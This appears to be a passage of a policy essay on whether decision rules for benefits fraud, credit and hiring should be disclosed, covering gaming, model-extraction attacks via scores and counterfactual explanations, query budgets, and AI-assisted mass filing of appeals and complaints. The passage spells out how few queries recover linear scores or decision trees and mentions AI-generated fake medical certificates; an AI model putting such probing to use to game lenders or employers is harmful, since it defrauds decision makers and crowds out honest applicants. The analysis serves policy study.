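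Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, took the state to court over SyRI. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. In February 2020 the court ruled against the state (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. According to ESCR-Net (2020), a network of human rights groups, the government's interests were not strong enough to justify the intrusion, and the court ordered it to stop using SyRI.

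Human Rights Watch (2020) stressed that people under suspicion could hardly contest the decision to investigate them without knowing how the model worked. The court was not persuaded that the authorities had to keep this secret. The ruling concerned a law that offered too few safeguards, so it doesn't mean that a government must publish every fraud model.

The state's argument about conduct was also too vague. A model might flag homes with very low water use, because someone who claims to live alone there may really live with a partner elsewhere. A cheat who knows this can leave a tap running, but an honest claimant who spent two months in hospital also needs to know it, or she won't think to send in her hospital records. If the model instead flags people who report a new job late, and disclosure leads them to report it on time, the government gets what it wants. The government would therefore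 have to justify secrecy separately for each indicator.

The same dispute has reached France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to inspect. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of two older versions and published an analysis in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed or living in a poor neighbourhood raised a person's score. CNAF had refused to release the version then in use, arguing that this would help fraudsters. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked the court to end the scoring.

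The gaming argument looks weak for features like these. Few people will give up a benefit, find a job or move house to avoid an inspection, and finding a job would be a good outcome. Someone could lie about her income, but inspectors already look for that kind of fraud and can check income against tax records. The old code did reveal that inspections fell heavily on poor people, which the public could reasonably want to argue about. Publishing retired versions is a useful compromise, although it gives away more if the current version is similar.

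### Reconstructing a secret credit score

Secrecy can also provoke people to work out the rule together. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, treats its scoring formula as a trade secret, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld this in 2014. In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany started OpenSCHUFA, a campaign to reconstruct the formula. They asked people to request their own SCHUFA records, which are free by law, and donate them to the campaign.

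More than 2,000 volunteers shared their records. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed them and found people with poor scores whose files contained nothing negative. They could not recover the formula, partly because the volunteers were not a representative sample of the population. Still, although the right of access gave each person only her own record, pooling the records exposed a problem in the scoring.

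The volunteers had to recruit strangers and explain in public what they were doing. A fraud ring can pool its members' records quietly, and it needs to understand only the part of the formula it wants to exploit. So journalists and consumer groups may take longer than criminals to work out a secret score. In 2025 SCHUFA itself announced a simpler score with twelve criteria, whose points consumers could check.

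### Rules that can survive disclosure

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when people start gaming them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this fails badly. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data, but the error rose to about 4,200 once the simulated people responded to the rule. Each retrained rule looked accurate on the latest data and failed when people adapted again. After 1,000 rounds, the error was still fluctuating between about 1,100 and 8,400. A rule that anticipated the responses had an error of about 7. The researchers chose the numbers to show how harmful manipulation can be, so most real cases will be milder.

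Some features that people can easily fake are still informative. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was easy to change but was among the best predictors of income or intelligence. Banning all such features can leave a rule with no useful information. The resistant rule instead gives a feature less weight if people can easily change it, particularly if some people can change it much more easily than others.

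Another approach is to use features that cause the outcome. If studying makes students more capable, an exam that rewards studying does some good even when students study only to pass. Similarly, a lower debt share leaves a borrower with more money for repayments. But Keith changed the record of his debts without changing the debts, so the lender needs both a feature that causes repayment and a record of that feature that is hard to falsify.

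Rules based only on direct causes aren't always the most accurate either. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *When predictions face adversarial interventions*, model a decision maker who picks a prediction rule and an adversary who then interferes with the features. They prove that a rule based on what they call the stable blanket, a set of features whose relation to the outcome holds up under interference, does at least as well as a rule based on direct causes alone. A lender would need to know a good deal about what causes what before it could find such a set.

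Features that are hard to fake can also disadvantage honest people. Applicants can't fake their age, but someone refused because of her age can't do anything to change it. Two years of on-time payments are also harder for someone with an irregular income than for someone with savings. A lender that chooses features only for their resistance to gaming may have a rule that is safe to publish but gives people like Omar no way to qualify.

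### Criteria, weights, thresholds and audit triggers

A decision maker can publish part of a rule and withhold the rest. The criteria are usually the safest part to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people should generally know what an algorithm predicts, since they can't change the decision maker's choice of target. In Kenya, telling people the target and the kinds of data used had little effect on accuracy. The ordinary rule's error was $3.66 when people had no reason to change their behavior and $3.78 when they were told this information, a difference that could be due to chance.

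Disclosing a criterion can help even people who can't change whether they meet it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer that prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall can't game this preference, but if she knows about it, she can point out that she is quicker at the lower shelves. The risk of gaming is greater when the decision maker relies on what people report about themselves. In Indonesia, a census disclosed a criterion by asking about flat-screen televisions, and households under-reported them by 16% in a later survey, as Björkegren and colleagues note.

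Disclosing the weights is riskier because it shows applicants which changes are worth making. The Kenyan experiment measured roughly this kind of disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg would often publish the features and withhold the weights, as banks and credit bureaus do. This makes gaming harder, but it also keeps honest applicants from knowing how much each change would help. Omar might spend his savings paying off a small loan that hardly counts. The lender could at least say whether each feature raises or lowers an applicant's chances and which few matter most.

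When a threshold is published, people can do just enough to meet it and then stop. A refused applicant can also see whether she missed it by one point or by thirty, and so whether it is worth appealing to correct a small error in her file. The risk of gaming grows when the people who fill in the forms know the whole rule. In Colombia, local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues quote anecdotal evidence of people hiding their assets and "borrowing and lending children".

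The case for secrecy is strongest for audit triggers, the signs that lead an authority to inspect someone. If the authority publishes them, people who don't show these signs learn that they are unlikely to be inspected. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps both its audit formula and each taxpayer's score secret for this reason. Some triggers work only while they are secret. A gang's meeting place may be an excellent sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it and meets somewhere else.

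An authority can rely less on secret triggers by choosing some inspections at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding one. It can also wait to give reasons until it has inspected someone and secured the evidence. The woman who was in hospital would then learn that her water use had raised suspicion and could explain it before she lost her benefits, although a cheat would also learn what had raised suspicion and could tell others.

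## How decisions, reasons and appeals reveal the boundary

A lender that publishes nothing about its rule still has to tell each applicant whether it approved the loan. Anyone who wants to learn the rule can use an application as a query, which is a case submitted to see how the system decides it. An appeal with one figure changed is also a query. People learn the rule faster when they can make more queries and when each answer reveals more.

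### What each kind of answer reveals

A plain yes or no reveals the least. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 and approves everyone above a secret threshold. Someone who can choose her score and wants to find the threshold first tries 0.50. If the lender refuses, the threshold must be in the upper half, so she tries 0.75 next. She keeps testing the middle of the remaining range, and each answer halves it. After seven answers the range is 1/128 of the scale, so she knows the threshold to within 0.01.

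Although real applicants choose their figures rather than their score, a similar search works if the rule is linear. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose total reaches the threshold. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026), Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that yes-or-no answers are enough to estimate such a rule to any desired precision. Each further round of queries halves the remaining error, so greater precision takes only a few more rounds.

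People can also learn from decisions on cases they didn't choose. If a linear rule approved two applicants, it will approve anyone whose figures lie on the straight line between theirs. If it refused one applicant and approved another, it will also approve anyone further along the line from the first to the second. Otto and colleagues give a quick way to work out everything that follows from a given set of results. This makes it easier for applicants to infer a hidden rule from what happened to their friends, as Ghalme and colleagues assumed they do.

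A numeric score reveals much more. Suppose the lender's score is linear and uses income, debt share and years in the current job. A prober submits a case and gets 52 points. Starting from the original case each time, she raises the income by 100 euros and gets 53, lowers the debt share by one percentage point and gets 54, and adds a year in the job and gets 55. These changes add one, two and three points, so four answers give her the whole formula. In general, a linear score with d features has d weights and one constant, so d+1 well-chosen answers recover it exactly. If the lender converts the total into a probability with a standard formula, she can convert it back. Rounding makes her copy slightly less accurate.

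A counterfactual explanation can reveal even more than a score. Suppose a lender considers only years in the current job and savings in thousands of euros, and approves anyone for whom twice the years plus the savings is at least 10. An applicant with two years and 1,000 euros has a total of 5. If the lender looks for the nearest approved case by straight-line distance, it will tell her that it would have approved four years and 2,000 euros. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the suggested changes, 2 and 1, are in the same proportion as the weights. She now knows the complete rule, because she knows that a year counts twice as much as 1,000 euros and that four years and 2,000 euros is exactly on the boundary. Otto and colleagues prove that one such explanation is enough however many features the rule has.

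Lenders usually give simpler reasons, like the letter that told Ruth, Omar and Keith only about their debt share. A lender that measures distance by adding up the changes can always find a nearest case that changes only one feature. In the example, it would tell the applicant that she needed four and a half years in her job. Recovering the rule then takes one more explanation than there are features. Some lenders might suggest a case slightly inside the boundary, so that a small change in the applicant's finances doesn't undo the approval. The prober then also needs the same number of yes-or-no answers, so a rule with ten features takes 11 of each.

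These proofs assume that the lender always returns the exact nearest case, that the prober knows how the lender measures distance, and that she can submit any figures she likes. They also apply only to linear rules, but that is limited reassurance because, as Otto and colleagues point out, banking regulation favours linear models for being easy to explain.

Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of thresholds, are harder to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that recovers them exactly. The prober starts with the whole range of possible cases and requests the nearest case to its centre that gets a different decision from the centre. The answer reveals a threshold, which divides the range into two boxes, and the prober repeats the step inside each box until every case in each box gets the same decision. In the worst case, the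 number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature. With three thresholds per feature, that product is 9 for two features but about 59,000 for ten. The attack also needs a service that will search inside any box the prober names, which is far more than a refusal letter offers. However, a prober who stops early still has a partial copy.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe. Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries with counterfactual explanations to copy a model, and the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a standard census dataset. In an earlier attack, Oksuz and colleagues used 100 queries to closely copy a simple model trained on breast cancer data. Detailed reasons can also expose the applicant. Luo and colleagues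 reconstructed people's private figures from reports showing how much each feature had contributed to their result, so an applicant who shares her report may unknowingly reveal such figures.

### A right to test the decision

Most of these attacks need more answers than a lender would normally give one person. The proposal in Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) would give people many more. Drawing on 168 legal cases, Stewart argues that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot check it. People refused a job, a loan or a home would therefore have a right to test altered versions of their application. They would have 30 days to request access, and the organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. For each test, they would see the score, its margin of error and their percentile rank among applicants, but nothing about the model's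 internal workings.

A test result could then support an appeal, for example if an edit that should make no difference turned a refusal into an acceptance or moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would have to justify the difference, and an adjudicator would decide whether the justification was good enough.

Stewart limits each applicant to 50 queries per decision and considers four kinds of user.

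| User | Means | Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant | 50 queries | Low | None needed |
| Sophisticated applicant | Repeated applications | Medium | Limits across applications |
| Coordinated group | Pooled queries | Medium to high | Pattern detection |
| Well-resourced adversary | Widely distributed queries | High | Testing through intermediaries |

Two of these safeguards would hinder honest applicants. The first limits queries across applications to ten a month. If it applies to everyone, an applicant would need five months to use her 50 queries, and she might not finish the standard tests for race, sex, age and disability in the first month, since Stewart estimates that they take 10 to 15 queries. The second, pattern detection, would flag cases such as 100 applicants submitting identical sequences of tests. But Stewart also wants organisations to run a standard set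 of tests for anyone who asks, which would produce the same pattern.

Stewart's main claim is that nobody could reconstruct a complex rule from 50 queries. With 10 to 50 features, 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible cases, and searching for the threshold on each of ten features would use all 50. But the share of cases covered is a poor measure of what a prober knows, since two points are enough to determine a whole straight line. The threshold argument would hold if the system answered only yes or no, but Stewart's system returns scores, so 50 queries are enough to recover a linear rule with up to 49 features.

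The claim therefore depends on interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a short credit history might count against older applicants but not younger ones. In the simplest case, where each pair of features adds one unknown weight, a rule with nine features has 46 unknowns (one constant, nine weights and 36 pairs), which is within the budget, but a rule with ten features has 56, which exceeds it. A large tree model, or a hiring model that reads free text, far exceeds it. So Stewart is probably right about the hiring systems that worry many applicants and wrong about the simple scorecard a cautious bank might use.

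### One way across is enough

Someone who wants a loan or an interview doesn't need to reconstruct the decision rule to find a change that would get them accepted. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) studies rules for which either the accepted or the refused cases form a single region without holes or dents. The number of queries needed to reconstruct such a rule can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding close to the smallest change that turns a refusal into an acceptance can take far fewer queries.

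Stewart's example shows how few queries this can take. Maria, a 58-year-old software engineer, applies for a senior job. The employer's screening system scores her 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She then tests four edits to her application, one at a time.

| Edit | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Pass |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 | Fail |
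| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Pass |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Pass |

Three of the four edits pass, and Maria still has 46 queries left. Interactions don't protect the employer, because each successful edit works with the rest of her application unchanged. Her report is good evidence that the system treats older applicants unfairly, but it also shows how to get past the system.

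How much harm the guide does depends on the edit. Changing the graduation year would be a lie, and the employer can catch it by asking for Maria's degree certificate. Rewording her experience may be truthful, and if she is as well qualified as she seems, an interview is the right result. Replacing J2EE and SOAP with Spring Boot and REST is harder to judge, because these are different tools, not just newer names. If the employer needs people who know the current tools, the higher score may be reasonable. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which edits should make no difference and leaves that question to the adjudicator.

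Maria's two wording edits are also the easiest for others to copy. A weaker applicant who sees her report can use the same phrases, and the employer may not find out before the interview. The results for graduation year and name are much less useful to that applicant if the employer checks documents. In a related point about explanations, Huang and Grote argue that the features that give grounds for a challenge, such as race or age, tend to be ones people can't easily change, while advice about the next application is useful only if it concerns things they can change. An employer could therefore let applicants test changes to verified facts generously and limit tests of wording more strictly. Limiting wording tests would hide some bias, since a system can penalise older people through the vocabulary they use.

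With a budget of 50 queries, almost anyone who keeps testing could also find grounds for an appeal. Stewart estimates that about 8% of edits would move an applicant by 20 percentile points or more, and about 40% by ten or more. At those rates, someone who uses all 50 queries would find about four edits that meet the higher threshold and 20 that meet the lower one. The proposed threshold of 15 points is between the two, so the number of edits that meet it would be too.

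### The precedent of fair housing tests

Stewart replies to worries about gaming that a similar practice has existed in American housing since the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Testers submit paired applications that differ only in a protected characteristic such as race, and a difference in treatment is evidence of discrimination. According to Stewart, the gaming that critics predicted never happened. The only source Stewart cites for this claim is a law journal article about class actions over employment discrimination.

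Even if the claim is true, housing tests differ from Maria's in two ways that matter. Stewart notes that they are carried out by trained testers working for civil rights organisations, not by people looking for a home. The testers don't want the flat, so they gain nothing from learning how to get it. The tests also concern characteristics that applicants can't change, so someone who learns that a landlord turns away Black tenants has evidence for a lawsuit but can't use it to trick the landlord.

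Maria tests her own application, sees the exact scores and may apply again next month. Stewart argues that honest applicants have no reason to game the system because their real qualifications matter, but this argument does not apply to applicants who lack them. The housing precedent is good support for letting professionals test for discrimination and for letting applicants test characteristics such as race and age, but it offers little support for letting applicants try out different wording.

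### Revealing less, and what it costs

The easiest way to make Stewart's budget more effective is to return only pass or fail. To recover a linear rule with ten features, a prober would then have to search for the crossing point on each feature, which would take about seven queries each, or around 70 in total instead of 11. But Maria would also lose evidence that her name affected her score. Changing it raised the score by 0.16 without getting her past the threshold, so she would see two refusals and conclude that her name made no difference. A compromise would be to report whether an edit moved the score by more than, say, 0.10. Maria would then still see that her name mattered, and a prober would learn much less than from exact scores.

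Decision makers can also give one reason instead of several. Oksuz and colleagues report that a varied set of counterfactual explanations, which gives honest applicants more options, also makes a model easier to copy. But a decision maker that gives only one reason gets to choose it. In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer tells Kenji that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white, but the employer has no incentive to mention that. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that outside auditors can rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations. There are so many valid explanations that a self-serving choice looks like ordinary variation. The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures, which would leave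 decision makers less room to choose.

Adding noise to the answers makes both probing and honest testing less reliable. If the employer adds a random error of typically 0.05 to every score, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 0.07. A gap as large as the 0.16 from Maria's name test would then appear by chance about once in 40 tests, so the employer could dismiss it as bad luck. Maria could repeat the test and average the results, but so could a prober, who would need 25 repetitions to reduce the error to 0.01. The employer can stop averaging from working by always giving the same noisy answer to the same question, but then Maria can't remove the error either.

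The evidence on noise is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan and colleagues slightly altered a model's explanations, which changed the accuracy of the attackers' copies by less than one percentage point. Ezzeddine and colleagues had more success with differential privacy, a method that adds a measured amount of randomness. Their private counterfactual explanations greatly reduced the advantage attackers gained from having explanations, and remained somewhat useful to users. But an inaccurate explanation can still harm the person who relies on it. If the lender tells Omar to get his debt share below 40% when the true limit is 37%, he may sell his car and be refused again. The lender could avoid this by promising to honour its letters for a few months.

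Delay works when the information soon goes out of date. Stewart suggests that users might have to wait 48 hours before contesting a decision about a post. Delay does less to protect a lender whose threshold stays the same all year. It slows down a search in which each query depends on the last answer. With a 48-hour wait at each step, finding a threshold in seven steps would take about two weeks. But the queries that reveal a linear score don't depend on one another, so a prober can send them all at once. Honest people may lose more from waiting than probers do. A post about tomorrow's demonstration is useless in two days, and an employer may have filled the job Maria applied for before she can show that the screening was unfair.

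Query budgets are best at protecting complex rules from a single prober. They are weaker when each answer reveals a lot, because someone who needs only a dozen queries looks like any honest applicant. People can also get around a budget by spreading their queries across many names. Stewart's 50 queries are fairly generous for honest applicants, since they are enough to test every combination of five suspect features, although six features would take 63. Huang and Grote suggest that applicants with a limited budget could test their most plausible suspicions first, or spread their queries over different kinds of features. Either way, an applicant needs some idea of what went wrong before she starts.

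Finally, a lender could suggest only changes that would make the applicant a better risk. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and colleagues that partly achieves this. Ordinary counterfactual explanations treat features as independent, although a higher income usually leads to higher savings. Karimi and colleagues model how features affect one another and look for the easiest action that would lead to approval. A lender that also knew which actions make repayment more likely could advise applicants to pay off a loan without mentioning that applying in the morning helps. This would suit Omar well. Keith could still misuse the advice by moving his debt to his brother, so the lender would have to check that he had actually paid it off.

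This approach disadvantages people who believe the decision was wrong. Ruth doesn't need to improve her finances, because the mistake is in the lender's file. Maria can't improve the year she graduated, and advice limited to improvements would leave out the edits that exposed the bias. A decision maker that restricts its reasons this way would also have to let people see their records and test facts such as age and name, which it can check against documents.

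## Mass filing and the limits of review capacity

A cap on queries makes a decision rule harder to learn, but it doesn't protect the people who read the appeals. Someone can overwhelm them by filing faster than they can read, without learning anything from their answers. AI has made this cheap. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could research, write and submit an appeal against a British council tax band for about 12p.

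### How a queue grows

Suppose a review office working at full capacity clears 2,000 challenges every working day but receives 2,500. The backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 50,000 after 100 working days. The office needs 25 working days to clear that many, so someone who files on day 100 waits five weeks.

In general, if *a* challenges arrive each day and the office clears *c*, the wait after *t* days is (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c*. A surge can therefore cause delays long after it ends. If arrivals fall back to 2,000 on day 101, the wait stays at 25 days indefinitely, because the office has no spare time to reduce the backlog. If they fall to 1,900, clearing it takes 500 working days, or about two years. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that many public services run this close to their limits.

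Longer filings have the same effect as more filings. If an office can normally clear 2,000 challenges a day and 2,000 arrive, but each takes 25% longer to read, it clears only 1,600 and the backlog grows by 400 a day. Some letters to German social courts have run to more than 4,000 pages.

### When nobody answers in time

If there is a deadline for review, there has to be a rule for challenges that nobody has reviewed by then. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,500 daily challenges are valid and that the other 1,000, all without merit, come from one firm. The reviewers decide correctly but can't tell in advance which challenges are valid, so a fifth of each group misses the deadline.

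If unanswered challenges succeed, the firm wins 200 undeserved outcomes a day. If it doubles its filings, the reviewers reach only 2,000 of 3,500 challenges, and the firm wins about 860. Each filing is more than twice as likely to succeed because the reviewers reach a smaller share of the challenges.

If unanswered challenges fail, the firm gains nothing, but 300 people with valid claims lose each day, rising to about 640 once the firm doubles its filings. This rule removes the motive for a firm that files challenges to win them, but it rewards anyone who files them to stop other people from being heard.

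The default also affects how much the decision maker spends on review. If unanswered appeals succeed, a lender loses every appeal it doesn't read, so it has a reason to hire reviewers. If they fail, the lender saves money by being slow and can leave Ruth's bank statement unread. Delay also helps some of the people who appeal. Someone who keeps a licence or a benefit until the office rules on her appeal gets an extra five weeks even if the appeal is hopeless.

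### Disputes about American credit reports

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute it receives, and it must correct or delete anything it can't verify. A lender that has lost its paperwork therefore can't keep a false debt on someone's file. But credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative items, can dispute accurate debts and hope that the lender doesn't reply in time. The Act lets bureaus drop frivolous disputes, so they have an incentive to label disputes frivolous to avoid investigating them.

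The bureaus can also meet the deadline by putting very little work into each dispute. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in March 2026 that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. That is roughly 890 items per worker per working day, or one every 28 seconds, so software presumably dealt with most of them. An overloaded office that must answer on time may give worse answers instead of building up a visible queue.

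Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, got several such answers. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and then complained to their regulator. All three replied that they had verified the debt. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the request had not come from her. She sued in January 2026. ProPublica reported in May that TransUnion had settled shortly after the story appeared.

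The deletion rule didn't help Sheppard, because the bureaus said they had verified the item. Then a check meant to stop unauthorised filings also blocked her.

### From 150,000 complaints to 5.8 million

Sheppard turned to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that forwards complaints to companies, requires responses and publishes data on how the companies handled them. It received about 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2019.

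Published totals for complaints to the CFPB in 2025 range from over 4 million to 6.6 million, partly because they count different things. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025, citing surge in credit reporting disputes* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's annual report, gives 6.6 million complaints across all financial products, including about 5.8 million about credit or consumer reporting. In June 2026 the CFPB reported "more than five million" and an increase of more than 3,700%. That percentage fits 5.8 million, which is an increase of about 3,770%, but not five million, which would be about 3,230%. ProPublica's May article reported over 4 million credit-reporting complaints without explaining the count. The best figure is probably 5.8 million, but that isn't the number of people who complained, because one person can file against all three bureaus and then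 file again.

The CFPB blames credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act for individuals, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores, but it doesn't say how many complaints each accounts for. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three Credit Reporting Companies*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that the agency offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way of telling abuse from legitimate concerns. The group thinks real errors drive the complaints. Its separate brief (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission study that found one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one.

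If those rates still hold for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 40 million files contain an error, far more than the number of complaints. But errors can't explain the growth in complaints, because they didn't become almost forty times more common in six years. Complaining must have become easier, more familiar or more profitable, which would bring in people with real errors as well as people with none. Estimating the size of each group would require properly investigating a random sample of complaints, and neither the CFPB nor the National Consumer Law Center offers such a study.

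The three bureaus reported closing 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than a third of that year's credit-reporting complaints, which casts some doubt on the idea that nearly all complaints are spurious. However, some of these corrections may have removed accurate debts that weren't worth defending, and the CFPB says companies have used the non-monetary relief category inconsistently.

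ProPublica found that relief varied widely between the credit bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, while Equifax mostly kept up with the growing volume. The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, many of them from credit-repair firms, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel.

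Pressure from the regulator seems to explain the swings in relief better than the number of complaints does. It is hard to see why a flood of bad complaints would affect Experian so much more than Equifax. The difference more likely arose because Equifax had just signed a legally binding agreement with the CFPB to improve how it handles disputes, and the agency then froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions under its new leadership. Relief had also collapsed once before, when chatbots could not have been the cause. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) reports that it fell from nearly 25% of the complaints covered in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. It recovered after the agency criticised the bureaus in 2022.

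### The portal changes of 2026

In February 2026 the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before they can complain. The notices warn that a company might ignore a credit-reporting complaint if the person hasn't already disputed the error with the credit bureau. In June the agency announced identity checks by email and mobile phone, and required third parties to disclose their involvement. It is also considering new response categories that would let credit bureaus send back a complaint if the person skipped the direct dispute or appears to be abusing the system.

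Sending people to the credit bureau first makes some sense, because the bureau can fix a simple mistake without involving a regulator. But nobody outside the bureaus knows how many people get help through their internal systems, and the CFPB had earlier said that companies can't reliably verify whether someone has already filed a dispute. If a bureau could return complaints from people who hadn't disputed the error with it first, it would be judging whether people may complain about it, so the CFPB would need to check a sample of the returned complaints.

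The agency also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 calendar days. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that this could affect how the public discusses delays. On day 100, the imaginary review office has just finished the cases that arrived by day 80, so its oldest unread case has waited 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. Under the new definition, the office would have no backlog, even with 50,000 unread cases. The CFPB's own queue is less of a concern, since it forwards 97% of complaints within a day to the bureaus, which must then handle them.

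### How much of the growth is due to AI

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests enough to substantially strain a government service. They searched 12 countries with the help of language models and found 84 likely cases in 11 of them. The word "agentic" is a little misleading, because in 87% of the cases the main cause was that AI made legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and people generally did the rest by hand. Most users were ordinary people acting in good faith. A few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter rolls, and in Brazil people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

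A case entered the collection only if an official or another credible source blamed AI, so the collection is better evidence of what officials believe than of what caused the surges. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has had one of the clearest surges in cases. Its caseload rose from a little over 30,000 a year to about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 the year after, and its president, Adam Hatcher, expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. Hatcher said the only reasonable inference was that AI was the main cause. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, are more cautious, because new laws and local circumstances also change how many people bring cases, and nobody has established how AI would produce the increase. People might use it to learn that their problem is a legal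 one, to find the right tribunal, or to write the claim. A tribunal needs to know which, because shortening a form would not reduce the number of claims from people who have only just learned that they can bring one.

Complaints to the European Ombudsman about EU institutions rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The European Ombudsman (2026) attributes this partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help. The office opened only 19% more inquiries, up from 415 to 492. That is about 6 additional inquiries for every 100 additional complaints, compared with 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints the year before. The office may have lacked the staff to open more, but many of the new complaints may also have been outside its remit, a problem it has been trying to reduce.

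Appeal backlogs can grow for reasons other than AI, as they have in British tribunals. Nearly 330,000 appeals against decisions by the state were open in early 2026, twice as many as before the pandemic. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, dates the increase to 2021–22, before chatbots were in wide use. It attributes the growth largely to more people asking the state for decisions, for example about support for children with special educational needs. The Home Office also worked through its asylum backlog faster, which produced more refusals to appeal against. Tribunals resolved about as many cases per sitting day as before. The institute calculates that 13% more sitting days over four years could have offset the rise in social security appeals, with 21% more needed for special educational needs and 35% more for asylum and immigration. These are ordinary shortages of staff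 and money, much like the imaginary office's need for 25% more reviewers.

### Cheap access to valid claims

The right response to mass filing depends on why people file, though an overloaded reviewer may not care. One useful question is whether the additional filers would have won if they had been able to afford a lawyer. If so, AI has helped them get something they were already entitled to.

The uphold rate, the share of decided challenges that succeed, gives some indication of whether the added challenges have merit. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that caseloads at six British complaints bodies grew by 16% to 42% in two years. Several of these bodies had noticed more AI-written complaints, yet recent uphold rates at four of them ranged from 71% to 86%. A large increase in worthless complaints should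 have lowered these rates, unless staff screened them out before a decision. Staff may well have done so, since the parliamentary and health ombudsman received over 123,000 enquiries in 2024–25 and considered only 9,692 complaints.

Some offices have relied on people giving up. The European Commission often ignores requests for documents for months, and Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, describes building an agent to file such requests and pursue the appeals. If thousands of people did the same, they would overwhelm the Commission with requests it has a legal duty to answer. Budgets can also depend on people giving up. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps everyone entitled to a benefit to claim it, the government has to find the money or cut the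 benefit, even if nobody cheats.

Governments often respond to surges in filings by making it harder to file, for example by charging fees, because they can do so quickly. These barriers deter people who are poor or bad with computers more than they deter professionals. Offices can also try to process more cases.

### Triage, grouping and AI-assisted review

Triage means taking a quick first look to decide which cases need a full review. If a first look takes a tenth as long as a full review, screening all 2,500 daily challenges takes as long as 250 full reviews and leaves time for 1,750. If the first look removes 800 of the 1,000 worthless challenges and wrongly removes 75 of the 1,500 valid ones, 1,625 remain for full review, and the queue starts to shrink.

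Each day, 75 people lose a valid claim after a brief first look. This is far better than the 300 who lose one when unanswered challenges fail, and the office can reduce the number further. It has time for 125 more reviews a day, so it could fully review 100 randomly chosen rejections. It would find about nine valid claims, which it could reinstate, and it would learn how often first-look rejections are wrong.

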